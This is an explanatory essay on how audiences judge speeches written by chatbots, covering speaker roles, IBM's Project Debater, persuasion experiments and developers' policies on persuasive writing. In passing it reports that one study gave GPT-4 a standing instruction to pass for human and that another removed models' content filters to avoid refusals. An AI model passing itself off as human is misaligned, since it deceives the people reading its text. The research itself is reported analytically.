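# How audiences judge speeches that an AI wrote or could have written

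## Who writes a speech, who gives it, and what is being judged

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text, and a chatbot is a language model set up for conversation. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to ask a chatbot for a speech and read the result aloud, as some clergy, novelists and politicians have done. Researchers have tested, mostly with written texts, how people judge such work and whether their judgement changes once they know who or what wrote it.

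Suppose a retired teacher gives a three-minute talk at a town meeting against closing the local library. The audience applauds. The teacher then says that a chatbot wrote the talk, word for word, from a two-sentence request typed that afternoon. Some people laugh and some feel cheated, though the words they clapped for are the same words. The scene raises four questions:

- Could a machine have written it? This is a question about what chatbots can produce, and a single good specimen is enough for a yes, though not for knowing how often the next one will be as good.
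- Can the audience tell? At the town meeting nobody did, but nobody had a reason to wonder.
- Does being told change their judgement? To find out, someone has to compare what people think of the talk with and without the information.
- Should it? People who judge identical words differently because of who or what they believe wrote them are applying a double standard. Experiments can show that they do this. Whether it is unfair is a matter for argument.

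Whether an audience can recognize an AI-written speech does not tell us how they will judge it. They might not recognize it but still think less of it once told, or they might recognize it immediately and not mind.

In a video uploaded on January 1, 2023, Rabbi Joshua Franklin of the Jewish Center of the Hamptons, in New York, gave a sermon about Joseph forgiving his brothers and what the story teaches about vulnerability. He warned the congregation beforehand that the sermon was plagiarized and afterwards asked them to guess who wrote it. They guessed wrong a few times, according to The Times of Israel's *Rabbi ‘plagiarizes’ AI sermon but says humans aren’t obsolete yet*, and Franklin then named ChatGPT. The Forward's *The rise of the robo-rabbi?* reported gasps. According to Fortune (2023), several congregants applauded at that point, and Franklin told them that their clapping was frightening.

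The episode is poor evidence on most of the four questions. A chatbot could plainly produce a passable sermon. But the congregation knew from the start that Franklin had not written it, and guessing which of all possible writers did is a different task from judging whether the writer was a person or a machine. The applause came after the reveal, so it may have been for the sermon, the trick or the candour. Franklin thought the source ought to matter. He told The Forward that the program lacked a soul and "the ability to really understand what people need to hear".

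### Three roles in one speaker

The word "speaker" can refer to any of three roles, which the sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished in his essay "Footing", published in *Forms of Talk* (1981). The animator is the person who says the words aloud, "the talking machine". The author is whoever chose the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words establish and who is "committed to what the words say". A later handbook chapter, *Participation* (2004), describes the principal as the party held socially responsible for what is said.

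People assume that one individual fills all three roles in ordinary conversation and in lectures. Goffman's essay on the lecture describes listeners who assume that the speaker wrote the text, believes it, and knows more about the subject than they do. But exceptions are routine. Someone who reads a deposition aloud voices another person's words and position. A simultaneous interpreter may voice a speech that a politician is giving and a third person wrote, and the politician is still committed to what it says.

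Ghostwriting and the library talk are both splits of this kind. In ghostwriting, an accepted practice, one person writes words that another delivers as their own.

| | Animator | Author | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech the speaker wrote | Speaker | Speaker | Speaker |
| Ghostwritten speech | Speaker | Ghostwriter | Speaker |
| Chatbot-written speech | Speaker | Chatbot | Speaker |

The two borrowed speeches differ in one cell of this scheme. If the library talk contains a false figure about opening hours, the teacher has made a false statement, no matter who or what supplied the figure. O'Driscoll and McGreal (2026) reach the same view about academic papers in *Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship*, arguing that a chatbot can do much of the composing but a human has to remain the principal.

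The table oversimplifies the author's role. Goffman's author chooses sentiments as well as words. O'Driscoll and McGreal prefer the term "designer", for the party who works out how to express what the principal already has to say. That fits a speaker who arrives with an argument and wants help phrasing it. It fits the teacher less well, since the teacher's two-sentence request gives a position (keep the library open) and leaves the reasons, examples and emotional pitch to the program. A ghostwriter may supply all of that too, but a ghostwriter is a person who can ask what the client really thinks, refuse to write a line, and explain afterwards what a sentence meant. Calling a chatbot the author in Goffman's sense only identifies where the wording came from, and leaves open whether the program believes or intends anything.

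Several parties can also share a role, as when one person prompts the program and another vouches for what it writes. The Chinese Nobel laureate Mo Yan, presenting a book award to the novelist Yu Hua, told the audience that he had tried for several days to write the customary tribute and had produced nothing. Mo then asked a doctoral student for help, and the student used ChatGPT, which by NDTV's account wrote more than a thousand words of praise "in an instant".

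A speech can also have no principal. At a Cambridge Union debate on whether AI will destroy the human race, Julian Huppert, who directs a research forum at Jesus College, spoke against the proposition using only speeches that ChatGPT had generated. His own account, Jesus College, Cambridge's *Could AI destroy humanity?*, reproduces one that opens with "I stand before you as an AI". Another included thanks to Huppert for doing the voicing. Huppert was the animator and ChatGPT the author, but the "I" of the text was a friendly AI that was not exactly either of them. Goffman calls a character who appears inside the talk a figure. Nobody in the room was bound by what this figure promised. Huppert had taken the part somewhat as a joke, and came away worried by how persuasive it had been.

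A little evidence from email bears on how speakers might feel about giving a speech that an AI wrote. In the Danish study *Når ChatGPT tager ordet* (roughly, "When ChatGPT takes the floor"; Larsen, 2024), three people used ChatGPT to produce an email for an invented situation and were then interviewed. When they talked about composing the email, they described ChatGPT as a tool and the email as their own work. But when they talked about sending it, they said that the language did not sound like them, though they had approved every line and would still stand by the content. The interviews show that people can accept the principal's role while feeling that they have given up the author's, though three interviews are too few to show how common this is.

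### What a chatbot does with the request

Developers first train a language model to predict what comes next in a document. They run an immense number of texts through it, and a training procedure adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions. Good prediction takes more than grammar, and *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that continuing a speech by Barack Obama requires a model of Obama. Models also learn style from prediction. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model trained on enough 19th-century romantic poems can write new ones. Further training, called post-training, turns the predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding the kinds of answer that people prefer. When someone asks for a speech, the model writes it one word or piece of a word at a time, choosing each as a likely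 continuation of the request and the text so far. Some newer systems first generate pages of intermediate working. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that the choice of each word involves some chance, so the same request can produce a different speech the next time.

That element of chance is one reason to define an ordinary prompt strictly. An ordinary prompt is a request of a sentence or two that names the occasion, the speaker and the position, such as "Write a three-minute speech for a retired teacher to give at a town meeting, opposing the closure of the library." It involves no special technique and no picking among many drafts. If someone generates twenty versions and keeps the best, the audience is partly judging that person's taste. Special techniques cause a similar problem, for instance when the user pastes in a dozen of the speaker's old speeches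 for the model to imitate.

By this measure Franklin's sermon is a borderline case. In the request recited to the congregation, a single sentence, Franklin asked for about 1,000 words in the voice of a rabbi, connecting the week's Torah portion to intimacy and vulnerability, with a quotation from the writer Brené Brown. However, FOX 5 New York's *Long Island rabbi uses artificial intelligence to create sermons* reported six or seven prompts. For the closing speech, Huppert wrote a few short sentences asking for something impassioned, under a minute long, with a joke or two and a plea to vote "No". Huppert also had to tell ChatGPT what the other debaters had said, which any speechwriter would have needed to know.

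### How to test an audience

In a blind evaluation, the judges are not told who or what wrote the text. They may be asked to rate its quality or to say whether a person or a machine wrote it. The second task makes judges read with suspicion, whereas judges rating quality may never consider that a machine could have written the text.

Results on the hunting task mean little without the chance level, the accuracy that guessing would give. When half the texts are human and half are machine-written, the chance level is 50%, and a judge who scores 52% over a few dozen texts hasn't shown an ability to tell them apart. If 80 out of 100 texts are human, a judge can score 80% by answering "human" every time. Nobody could work out a chance level for Franklin's open question, "who wrote this?"

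A label experiment measures how being told who wrote a text affects people's ratings of it. Researchers show the same text to different groups, telling one that a human wrote it and another that an AI did. Because the words are identical, any difference in ratings beyond what chance would produce must come from the label. The label need not be true, and often it must be false for at least one group.

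A related design asks the same people for ratings twice. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), 261 participants in Japan read texts, including a political campaign speech, and rated the supposed author. The researchers then told them that AI had written some percentage of the text, from none to all of it, highlighted those sentences, and asked for the ratings again. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had actually generated every text, with light human correction. Asking the same reader twice keeps differences of taste between groups from affecting the comparison. But by the second round readers can see what the experiment is about, and some may change their answers because they think they are supposed to.

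Both designs can measure a disclosure penalty, which is the fall in ratings of a text or its sender when people are told that AI wrote it. Raj, Berg and Seamans apply the phrase to creative writing in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, and include cases where readers believe that a person wrote with an AI model's help. Measuring a penalty does not show that it is unfair, though the word can suggest this. For example, a reader may have a very good reason to mark down a love letter after learning that a chatbot wrote it.

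### What an audience may be rating

"Did they like the speech?" runs together at least four things.

Quality is how well made the speech is, including whether it is clear, well reasoned, and ends effectively. Someone who disagrees with all of it can still rate its quality highly.

Researchers can measure a speech's persuasiveness in two ways, which are easily confused. They can ask listeners how persuasive they found it, or they can ask for listeners' opinions on the issue before and after the speech. Only the second shows whether the speech changed anyone's opinion, since a listener may call a speech powerful and leave with the same opinion.

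Liking is whether people enjoyed the speech or were moved by it. It can be divided further. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated paintings separately for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning.

People who judge a speaker's character are judging a person rather than a text. Nakano and colleagues asked readers whether the author seemed trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, and whether they would want any further contact with the author.

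These ratings attach to different roles. Quality depends mostly on the author, while character belongs to the principal. Learning that a chatbot wrote the speech might be expected to hurt character ratings most, because the words are just as clear but no longer show that the speaker thought of them. The animator affects every rating through voice, timing and nerve. An experiment in which people read a printed text leaves the animator out, so a result about essays may not apply to a live audience.

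A live event has the opposite problem, because the effect of the text can't be separated from the effects of the performer and the other speeches. Huppert's side won the Cambridge debate by 81 votes to 39. But another debater, Brian Mullins, had argued the same side in his own words, the audience had watched a willing human performer read jokes, and Huppert gives no count of the audience's opinions before the debate. We therefore can't tell how many of the 81 were persuaded by ChatGPT's speeches.

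## IBM's debating machine and other early machine-written speeches

Before ChatGPT, getting a computer to write a speech was a research project. The attempts from those years show how much work a passable speech used to take, but they are not a guide to current chatbots.

Bullock and Luengo-Oroz (2019), of the United Nations initiative Global Pulse, wanted to find out how easily someone could fake a political leader's remarks. In *Automated Speech Generation from UN General Assembly Statements*, they took a small language model already trained on Wikipedia articles and trained it further on 7,507 speeches given at the UN General Assembly between 1970 and 2015. The further training took under 13 hours on rented computers and cost as little as $7.80.

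The researchers typed the beginning of a sentence or paragraph and the model continued it. On subjects that come up regularly at the General Assembly, they report that the model produced coherent text about 90% of the time, but each passage was only two to five sentences long, far shorter than a speech. The samples they printed sound right but make less sense on close reading. In one, the United States and the Soviet Union sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, five years after the Soviet Union dissolved. Another, about an attack in Mogadishu, expresses hope that the country's children "are left alone in the process of rebuilding their societies". Hateful openings worked less well because the model kept returning to diplomatic language. A passage that starts by calling refugees terrorists soon includes the sentence "It is a humanitarian duty."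 Even after several reruns, only about 60% of these passages were acceptable.

Bullock and Luengo-Oroz wrote that a little editing could often make the text indistinguishable from a person's. But they didn't test this on readers, and they left measuring how much editing it would take to future work. The 90% figure is the share of passages that were coherent, and it doesn't measure how many would have fooled readers.

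*Political Speech Generation* (Kassarnig, 2016) describes an older program that used speeches from US congressional debates of 2005, grouped by party and by whether the speaker supported the bill. The program took the last five words of its output, found every word that had ever followed those five in the chosen group, and picked one at random, favouring words that were common in speeches on the same topics. Every run of six words therefore came from a real speech, which helps explain why Kassarnig found the grammar very good. The program did not plan where the speech was going. Kassarnig also tried a neural network of the same broad type that Global Pulse later used, but trained it only on the congressional speeches. After about 14 hours of training, most of its sentences were ungrammatical, which shows how much starting with Wikipedia helped Global Pulse.

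### How Project Debater built a speech

IBM began work on Project Debater in 2012, aiming to put it on stage against a champion human debater. After 15 minutes of preparation, the system had to give an opening speech of up to four minutes, a rebuttal of the same length, and a two-minute closing. It composed these speeches mostly by finding and arranging text that people had already written (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021, *An autonomous debating system*).

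IBM's debating machine drew mainly on an archive of about 400 million newspaper articles, which IBM had split into sentences and indexed in advance. Given a motion such as "We should subsidize preschool", the system searched the index for sentences likely to contain a claim or a piece of evidence. Neural networks ranked the results, and other components determined which side each sentence supported. This process, called argument mining, takes more than matching keywords. Slonim, the project's lead researcher, illustrates this in his *Project Debater* slides with the motion that blood donation should be mandatory. A sentence reporting that donors are 88 percent less likely to suffer a heart attack is evidence for the motion, but one reporting that students make up about 80 percent of donors is only on the same subject.

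The second source was a library of general arguments, most of them written by hand. According to a New Yorker article excerpted in *Articles repérés par Hervé Le Crosnier*, a debate champion who advised the team in 2016 told them that, for a debater, banning prostitution and banning alcohol were the same debate. IBM's experts then wrote arguments that would fit many motions, such as the claim that a ban may create a black market. The system still had to work out when an argument applied. In Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, Slonim gives the example of a ban on internet cookies, which nobody expects to create a black market.

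To assemble the speech, the system removed redundant arguments and clustered the rest by meaning. It gave each cluster a theme, such as poverty, and chose which clusters and arguments to keep. It then filled in a template: a greeting, a framing of the issue, general arguments from the library, a preview of the main points, and a paragraph for each cluster. A synthetic voice read the speech aloud.

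Across 78 motions, mined sentences made up 42% of the text, the library 27%, stock phrases 18% and rebuttal the rest. It is hard to say who the author was in Goffman's sense, because journalists and IBM's experts had supplied most of the wording, while the software had selected and ordered it.

The method could go badly wrong. Slonim's slides show a stock line that introduces "a welcome alternative" to the topic, offering adoption as the alternative to surrogacy and global cooling as the alternative to global warming. On a motion to increase the use of artificial insemination, the speeches included arguments about livestock. The system also depended on what newspapers had covered. In one set of motions, the low-scoring ones averaged 793 words over three speeches and the high-scoring ones averaged 1,496, largely because the system had found less to quote for the low-scoring motions.

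### The blind comparison

Slonim and colleagues tested the opening speeches in a blind evaluation. For each of the 78 motions they collected up to nine speeches:

| Source of the speech | Speeches per motion |
|---|---|
| Project Debater | 1 |
| GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, tuned on about 2,000 debate speeches | 1 |
| Separate arguments from another tuned GPT-2, strung together | 1 |
| A program that summarizes documents | 1 |
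| Arguments from a search engine for arguments, strung together | 1 |
| Arguments by human writers, strung together (23 motions only) | 1 |
| Arguments that Project Debater found and people checked, strung together | 1 |
| Expert human debaters (77 motions) | 2 |

Fifteen crowd workers read each speech, imagined themselves in the audience of a debate and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that it was a good opening speech for its side. Project Debater averaged about 4.1, higher than every other automatic system and both sets of strung-together human arguments. The tuned GPT-2 averaged about 3.2. The expert debaters scored slightly higher than Project Debater, a statistically significant difference.

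The format probably put the experts at a disadvantage, because they had spoken their speeches aloud and the raters read transcripts. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) reprints an expert's speech in favour of a higher fuel tax, with doubled words and an "I don't know" that a listener would hardly notice but that look careless on the page.

The raters also seem to have been generous, so their ranking is more trustworthy than their scores. The tuned GPT-2's speech on the same motion recommends a tax "if the cost of fuel exceeds the cost of fuel". If speeches like that averaged slightly above the neutral score of 3, then 4.1 is weaker evidence of quality than it looks.

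A second test came closer to a full debate. Twenty raters per motion read Project Debater's opening, a human expert's speech against it, and Project Debater's reply. On 50 of the 78 motions, their average agreement that the first speaker had performed decently was 4 or more. No human debater's replies were tested this way, so we don't know what a good human debater would have scored.

### The 2019 debate on preschool

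The public contest took place in San Francisco on February 11, 2019, at IBM's Think conference. Project Debater had to argue that governments should subsidize preschool. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 world universities championship. The audience voted before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes between the two polls would win.

Before the debate, 79% of the audience agreed with the machine's side and 13% disagreed. Afterwards, according to The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019), 62% agreed and 30% disagreed. Natarajan won by a swing of 17 points among the people who voted both times, who numbered 416 according to Government Technology.

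This result is weak evidence of which debater was more persuasive. As Slonim and colleagues point out, Project Debater could win over at most the 21% who did not already agree with it, whereas Natarajan could win over up to 87%. If each had converted about one in four of the people who started on the other side, Natarajan would have gained roughly 20 points and the machine roughly 3, a swing of 17. The published totals don't show how many people moved in each direction, so they are compatible with two equally persuasive speakers and also with a machine that persuaded nobody.

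IBM had chosen the motion from its test set as one likely to produce a meaningful debate. Natarajan told the New Yorker that he first wondered whether preschool subsidies were even controversial in the United States.

The delivery mattered too. TechTarget's *IBM's Project Debater loses debate but shows off AI prowess* (2019) described the voice as monotone and its rhythm as irregular. The speeches were sometimes pointed, as when the system asked of its opponents, "Would they prefer poor people on their doorsteps, begging for money?" But it largely failed to address Natarajan's repeated point that governments have limited budgets. He had decided in advance to accept the machine's facts and dispute the conclusions drawn from them, since he could never match its archive.

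The New Yorker's writer thought at first that this had won the debate, but noticed after watching it twice more that Natarajan had never really rebutted the claim that preschool subsidies pay for themselves. Felix's *Should we subsidise pre-schools?* (2019) reports that 58% of the audience said Project Debater had better enriched their knowledge of the topic, against 20% for Natarajan. Slonim said the system beat its human opponents on this question in almost all its debates. He also thought listeners gave its figures some credit because they knew a machine was quoting them, but nobody tested this by giving the same figures to a human speaker.

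Project Debater had done better in front of smaller audiences. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* reports that in 2018 the system won one debate and almost tied another. In a debate on telemedicine it changed the position of nine people, too few to support a strong conclusion. By November 2019 IBM was presenting the system as a helper. Fortune (2019) describes it assisting both human teams in a Cambridge Union debate on whether AI would do more harm than good. Huppert later read out ChatGPT's speeches at the same venue.

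### A conference speech without a warning

Everyone who watched Project Debater knew it was a machine. Jacob Vaus and Eli Weiss, whom ITVT's *Televisionation* (2020) introduced as Chapman University students, tried the opposite. They filmed AI-written scripts for their YouTube channel, Calamity AI, and a Brazilian technology conference, i2Ai, had invited them to speak about AI in the arts. Vaus recounts what happened in *Can an AI Write a Speech Better Than a Human?* (2022).

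The day before the conference, they stopped writing their own speech and fed what they had into a writing program called Shortly Read. They wrote the introductions and a lead-in, which ended by saying that the AI might continue with something like the following. The program continued, "I like blueberries." They kept generating until they had about 3,000 words, and agreed not to tell anyone. They spoke after Edward Hunter Christie, whom Vaus describes as the head of NATO's innovation unit. They put on button shirts, hung red curtains and read from printed pages.

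The speech began sensibly, with the channel's history and plans. It then confused the speakers' identities, presenting the two men as brothers who recalled working in Apple's "rap department". After a believable passage about designing an AI interface, the text turned abruptly to death near the end ("People die. That's not like a coincidence") and then to a cheerful farewell that mentioned "our mother".

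They spoke for 40 minutes and nobody interrupted. The host called it a "great presentation" and moved on to easy questions, such as why the channel had that name. The fourth question was whether AI had done the presentation. Vaus stammered that the questioner could believe whatever they chose, then slid under the table to hide his laughter.

Vaus concluded that the participants "were not fooled" and that AI could not write a convincing speech on its own, though it might make a useful co-writer for someone who kept it in check. The evidence for the first conclusion is one question. The rest of the audience may have been suspicious, bored or polite, and a host's praise at the end of a talk is close to automatic. The audience was also unusually alert, since they were attending a conference on AI and the speakers were known for performing what AI wrote. Even so, it took 40 minutes and three other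 questions before anyone asked. Vaus plausibly suggests that the speech came across as the work of two people who didn't know how to address an audience. Listeners can explain a strange speech without suspecting a machine, since people often give bad speeches.

Vaus thought tweaked lines and better acting might have made the talk believable. That would have meant going through the 3,000 words and cutting the brothers, the rap department and much else. Before ChatGPT, a coherent speech required either that kind of selection or a purpose-built system, and IBM's took about seven years to build. In 2025, Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, write 600-word speeches on 76 of Project Debater's motions, using one short request per speech. They kept every speech and cut only sentences that ran over the word limit. Five language models used as judges all rated these speeches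 above the expert debaters' speeches, but no people rated them.

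## What a chatbot returns when asked for a persuasive speech

Researchers have often tested whether machine-written text persuades people, but they have seldom used whole speeches. Most tests used typed conversations or messages of about 200 words, which take roughly a minute and a half to read aloud. The results are still relevant to speeches because several of the prompts researchers gave the chatbots were close to ordinary ones.

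### Short messages against human writers

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in November and December 2022, around the time ChatGPT appeared. For the first, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a two-sentence request for a message of about 200 words supporting a total smoking ban in public places. They gave the same request to people recruited online who already leaned towards the ban, and offered $100 for the most persuasive message. Participants rated their support for the ban from 0 to 100 before and after reading one message picked at random from 50. A control group read about an unrelated topic, such as the history of skiing.

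The table shows how much further each kind of message moved support than the control text did, in points on the 100-point scale. For the last column, other people each read five AI-written messages and picked the one they expected to work best.

| Policy | AI-written, random draft | Written by people | AI-written, picked from five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.62 | 3.36 | 5.04 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
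| Four other policies | 3.15 | not tested | not tested |

These effects are small, as is usual for a single political message. The random AI drafts and the human messages did about equally well. On the smoking ban, the results are compatible with anything from a human lead of 1.6 points to an AI lead of 2.1, so there could be a modest difference but not a large one. Readers weren't told who had written the messages, and in the assault weapons experiment about 95% of them thought a person had written the one they read, whether it came from a person or an AI.

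Those human writers were amateurs, but *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 with eight professional political consultants in late 2023. The 4,955 participants, about half of them Republicans and half Democrats, read messages for or against vaccine mandates, deportations and the claim that US elections are rigged. The prompt was one sentence asking for an argument of around 187 words, the average length of the consultants' messages, plus an instruction to return nothing else. GPT-4 also had a standing instruction to pass for human.

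GPT-4's messages moved opinion about 3 points further than the consultants' when they argued for a position and 2.4 points further when they argued against one. But the lead came from positions associated with the American right. GPT-4 did better by 6.3 points against vaccine mandates and by 4.1 points on rigged elections, while the researchers found no significant difference for the left-leaning positions. All eight consultants were Democrats, and they may have been worse at arguing for things they didn't believe. Their right-leaning messages were as long as their others, so they hadn't obviously put less effort into them. Each position also had only three consultant messages, so one weak message could have lowered the average.

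The fairest reading is that GPT-4 matched the consultants at their own kind of work, though the task was a little unfamiliar to them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that consultants may be more used to writing slogans or full-length speeches, and may spend weeks on a text with colleagues. The experiment also gives some support for using a plain prompt. When GPT-4 wrote in the role of a partisan Democrat or Republican, matching the role to the reader's party brought no significant overall advantage over the plain request.

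*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools studies that directly compared messages written by language models with messages written by people. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Neither had a detectable advantage on average, although a model could still be more persuasive than people on one subject and less persuasive on another.

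### Newer models, in conversation and debate

The largest recent experiments suggest that newer models persuade better than that, but they tested something less like a speech. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, recruited 19,145 people for two experiments in August and November 2025, using seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first, some participants chatted by text with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay lower in-state college tuition. Others watched a 30- to 60-second video of a human advocate making the same case. Compared with an unrelated video, the conversations raised support for the policy by about 20 percentage points and the advocate's video by 13.5.

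This doesn't show that a model writes a better speech than a campaign does. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over the conversation, several times what anyone can say in a minute, and it could answer each person's objections, while a speaker at a town meeting has one text for the whole room. Chen and colleagues also don't state in their main text whether participants knew they were talking to an AI, so the experiment may not have been blind. On their other issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the human video with a blank page, so they used a human result from an earlier study. The second experiment had no human comparison.

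Half the conversations in the experiments used a plain request to persuade, and the other half added instructions to rely on facts and evidence, which had worked well in earlier research. Overall, the added instructions made no clear difference. They helped Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat, but with OpenAI's GPT-5 they cut the persuasive effect from about 20 points to 11. A speaker who types a simple request may therefore do as well as one who adds such instructions, or better.

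Chen and colleagues then had a model score 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Opinions changed more in conversations where the chatbot urged a concrete action, such as phoning a state representative. They changed less in conversations with open rebuttal, and named sources and numbers made no detectable difference. But a chatbot may suggest such an action only after the person has started to agree, so a speechwriter can't tell from these patterns what to include.

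A debate is closer to public speaking. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 13 computer science undergraduates and three language models, in nine set-ups, argue about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. Each turn was limited to five sentences. More than 3,000 crowd workers compared short excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker. All nine model set-ups ranked above all 13 students, although the judges often disagreed about individual pairs and the students were unlikely to be expert debaters.

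Software also picked a formal winner in each of these debates by tracking which claims each side had made, defended, conceded or withdrawn. By that measure the models did substantially worse and the students held their own. Robinson and colleagues conclude that fluent rhetoric did not go along with strong argument in these debates. Part of the gap may reflect the rules. Conceding the opponent's main claim ended the debate, so a model could lose through a polite concession that didn't hurt its image with the audience. The formal contest tests a skill that a speech mostly doesn't need, since nobody at the town meeting makes the teacher defend each premise during the speech.

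### First drafts and chosen drafts

Results like these depend on whether the researchers used a random draft or the best of many. A random draft is what someone gets from typing one request, while the best of many partly reflects the taste of the person who chose it.

The benefit of choosing among a model's drafts depends on how much the drafts vary and how well the chooser can judge them. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, someone who could always identify the best one would gain, on average, 0.85 standard deviations by choosing from three drafts, 1.16 from five and 1.87 from twenty. Someone who chose at random would gain nothing on average.

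People who choose among drafts seem to fall somewhere in between. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, the messages people picked from sets of five beat the random drafts by an estimated 0.94 points across the two policies, though the confidence interval just includes zero. The teacher could probably get a slightly better talk by asking for five drafts, but might not recognize the best one.

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, show how much the method of selection can matter. In December 2021 they tested 8,221 Americans with six real propaganda articles from covert campaigns linked to Iran or Russia, and with GPT-3 articles making the same points. The model had more to go on than an ordinary prompt provides, including three sample articles to imitate. They measured how many readers agreed with each article's main claim:

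| What people read | Agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the subject | 24.4% |
| Every GPT-3 article | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from an improved prompt | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| Improved prompt, best of three articles | 52.7% |

Anyone who read the drafts could have dropped the two that missed the point, and without them the remaining gap with the original propaganda was too small to distinguish from chance. But the 52.7% comes from the best of the three articles on each subject, which Goldstein and colleagues identified from readers' responses. A propagandist would have to run a survey to do the same, and a speaker can't do that the night before a meeting. The figure is also probably somewhat too high, because the article that scores best in a survey usually owes part of its score to chance.

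### Whether the model will agree to write it

Chatbots rarely refuse to write persuasive speeches on mainstream political subjects. Chen and colleagues recorded no refusals in their first experiment and one in their second, when Claude discussed both sides of the question instead of arguing for one. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, GPT-4 even wrote arguments that US elections are rigged. Robinson and colleagues removed the models' content filters to prevent refusals, so their debates can't show how often the models would otherwise have refused.

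Developers have publicly explained why they allow chatbots to write persuasive speeches. In the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, its guiding document for Claude, the honesty rules apply to sincere assertions, meaning statements Claude puts forward as true. Arguing a side or writing persuasively at a user's request doesn't count as lying. Anthropic also wants Claude to be willing to make the strongest case for positions it does not hold.

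In the library example, if the teacher asks whether closing the library would save the town money, a slanted answer would mislead because the teacher wants to know what is true. A speech against the closure is different because the teacher has asked for a one-sided case and won't mistake it for Claude's verdict on the town budget. Leaving out the case for closure therefore deceives nobody in that exchange. In Goffman's terms, the teacher is the principal and Claude has only supplied the wording.

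This defence works well for one-sidedness but much less well for invented facts. If the program makes up a claim that library visits rose 40% last year, the teacher, who asked for advocacy and not for false evidence, will probably believe the number and repeat it. The defence also covers only the exchange between the program and its user. The audience at the meeting didn't ask for the speech, and the defence doesn't settle what the speaker owes them.

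OpenAI's published reasoning puts more weight on who should decide. Its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave, has them follow a chain of command: OpenAI's rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that models should follow this chain even when some people would disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained them to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, likewise defends people's freedom to explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions".

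OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allowed general political persuasion but ruled out content tailored to manipulate a particular person or demographic group. A speech to a whole town about its library is plainly allowed, but a message built around the known fears of one group of voters might not be.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, reorganizing the guidance around five values that include faithfulness to human intent and honesty (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A commissioned speech need not be dishonest under that definition, because it makes no claim about what the model knows, but presenting a made-up figure as real would be dishonest.

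The revision seems to have changed little for someone who wants a speech. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, when users may come to regret a request, such as help with an angry email, the model can raise the concern but should leave the decision to them. Under that rule, a chatbot asked for the library talk might mention that opponents are sure to bring up the cost, and then write the speech anyway.

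### How the speeches sound

The revised Model Spec also drops much of OpenAI's detailed guidance on style, so it does little to explain why so many machine-written speeches sound alike. Bai and colleagues measured some of the differences between their human and AI messages with software that counts kinds of words. The AI messages had more long words, fewer negations and far more uses of "we". "I" made up about one word in 10,000 in the AI messages, compared with one in 150 in the human ones. When the researchers repeated the smoking request with GPT-4 a year later, the language was very similar.

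Readers noticed some of this without suspecting that an AI was involved. They rated the writers of the AI messages as better informed, more logical, less angry and less inclined to tell stories than the human writers. Bai and colleagues found signs that the AI messages may have persuaded by seeming factual and calm, and the human ones by seeming original. That analysis is tentative because it rests on correlations between readers' impressions and their changes of opinion.

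The largest collection of AI-written speeches comes from *ParliaBench* (Koniaris, Tsipi and Tsanakas, 2025). The researchers had five small, freely available models each write thousands of speeches for the UK Parliament, given a party, a subject, a debate and a House. They then trained the models further on real parliamentary speeches from 2015 to 2022 and had them write again, which produced a total of 27,560 speeches to evaluate. Faulty outputs, such as speeches that strayed off the subject, were automatically replaced, so the collection isn't strictly made up of first drafts.

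The samples from before the extra training share several features. A Conservative speech on selling Hawk aircraft abroad calls a government decision "both commendable and timely", praises craftsmanship and innovation, and closes by urging "my esteemed colleagues" to give their support. It doesn't name a customer, a factory or a price. A speech on right-wing extremism proposes "three key actions", namely tougher laws, better education and more policing. Almost any member of any party could have given it. Gemma's speech on renewable energy and the one on extremism both use "Mr Speaker, I rise today".

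After the extra training, the speeches sound much more like those given in Westminster. One begins by telling an "hon. Gentleman" that he is absolutely right, in reply to a remark nobody had made. But the added local detail also introduced errors. A speech set in 2018 says that the atomic bombing of Japan and the founding of NATO both happened 70 years earlier, when the bombing was 73 years earlier and the founding 69.

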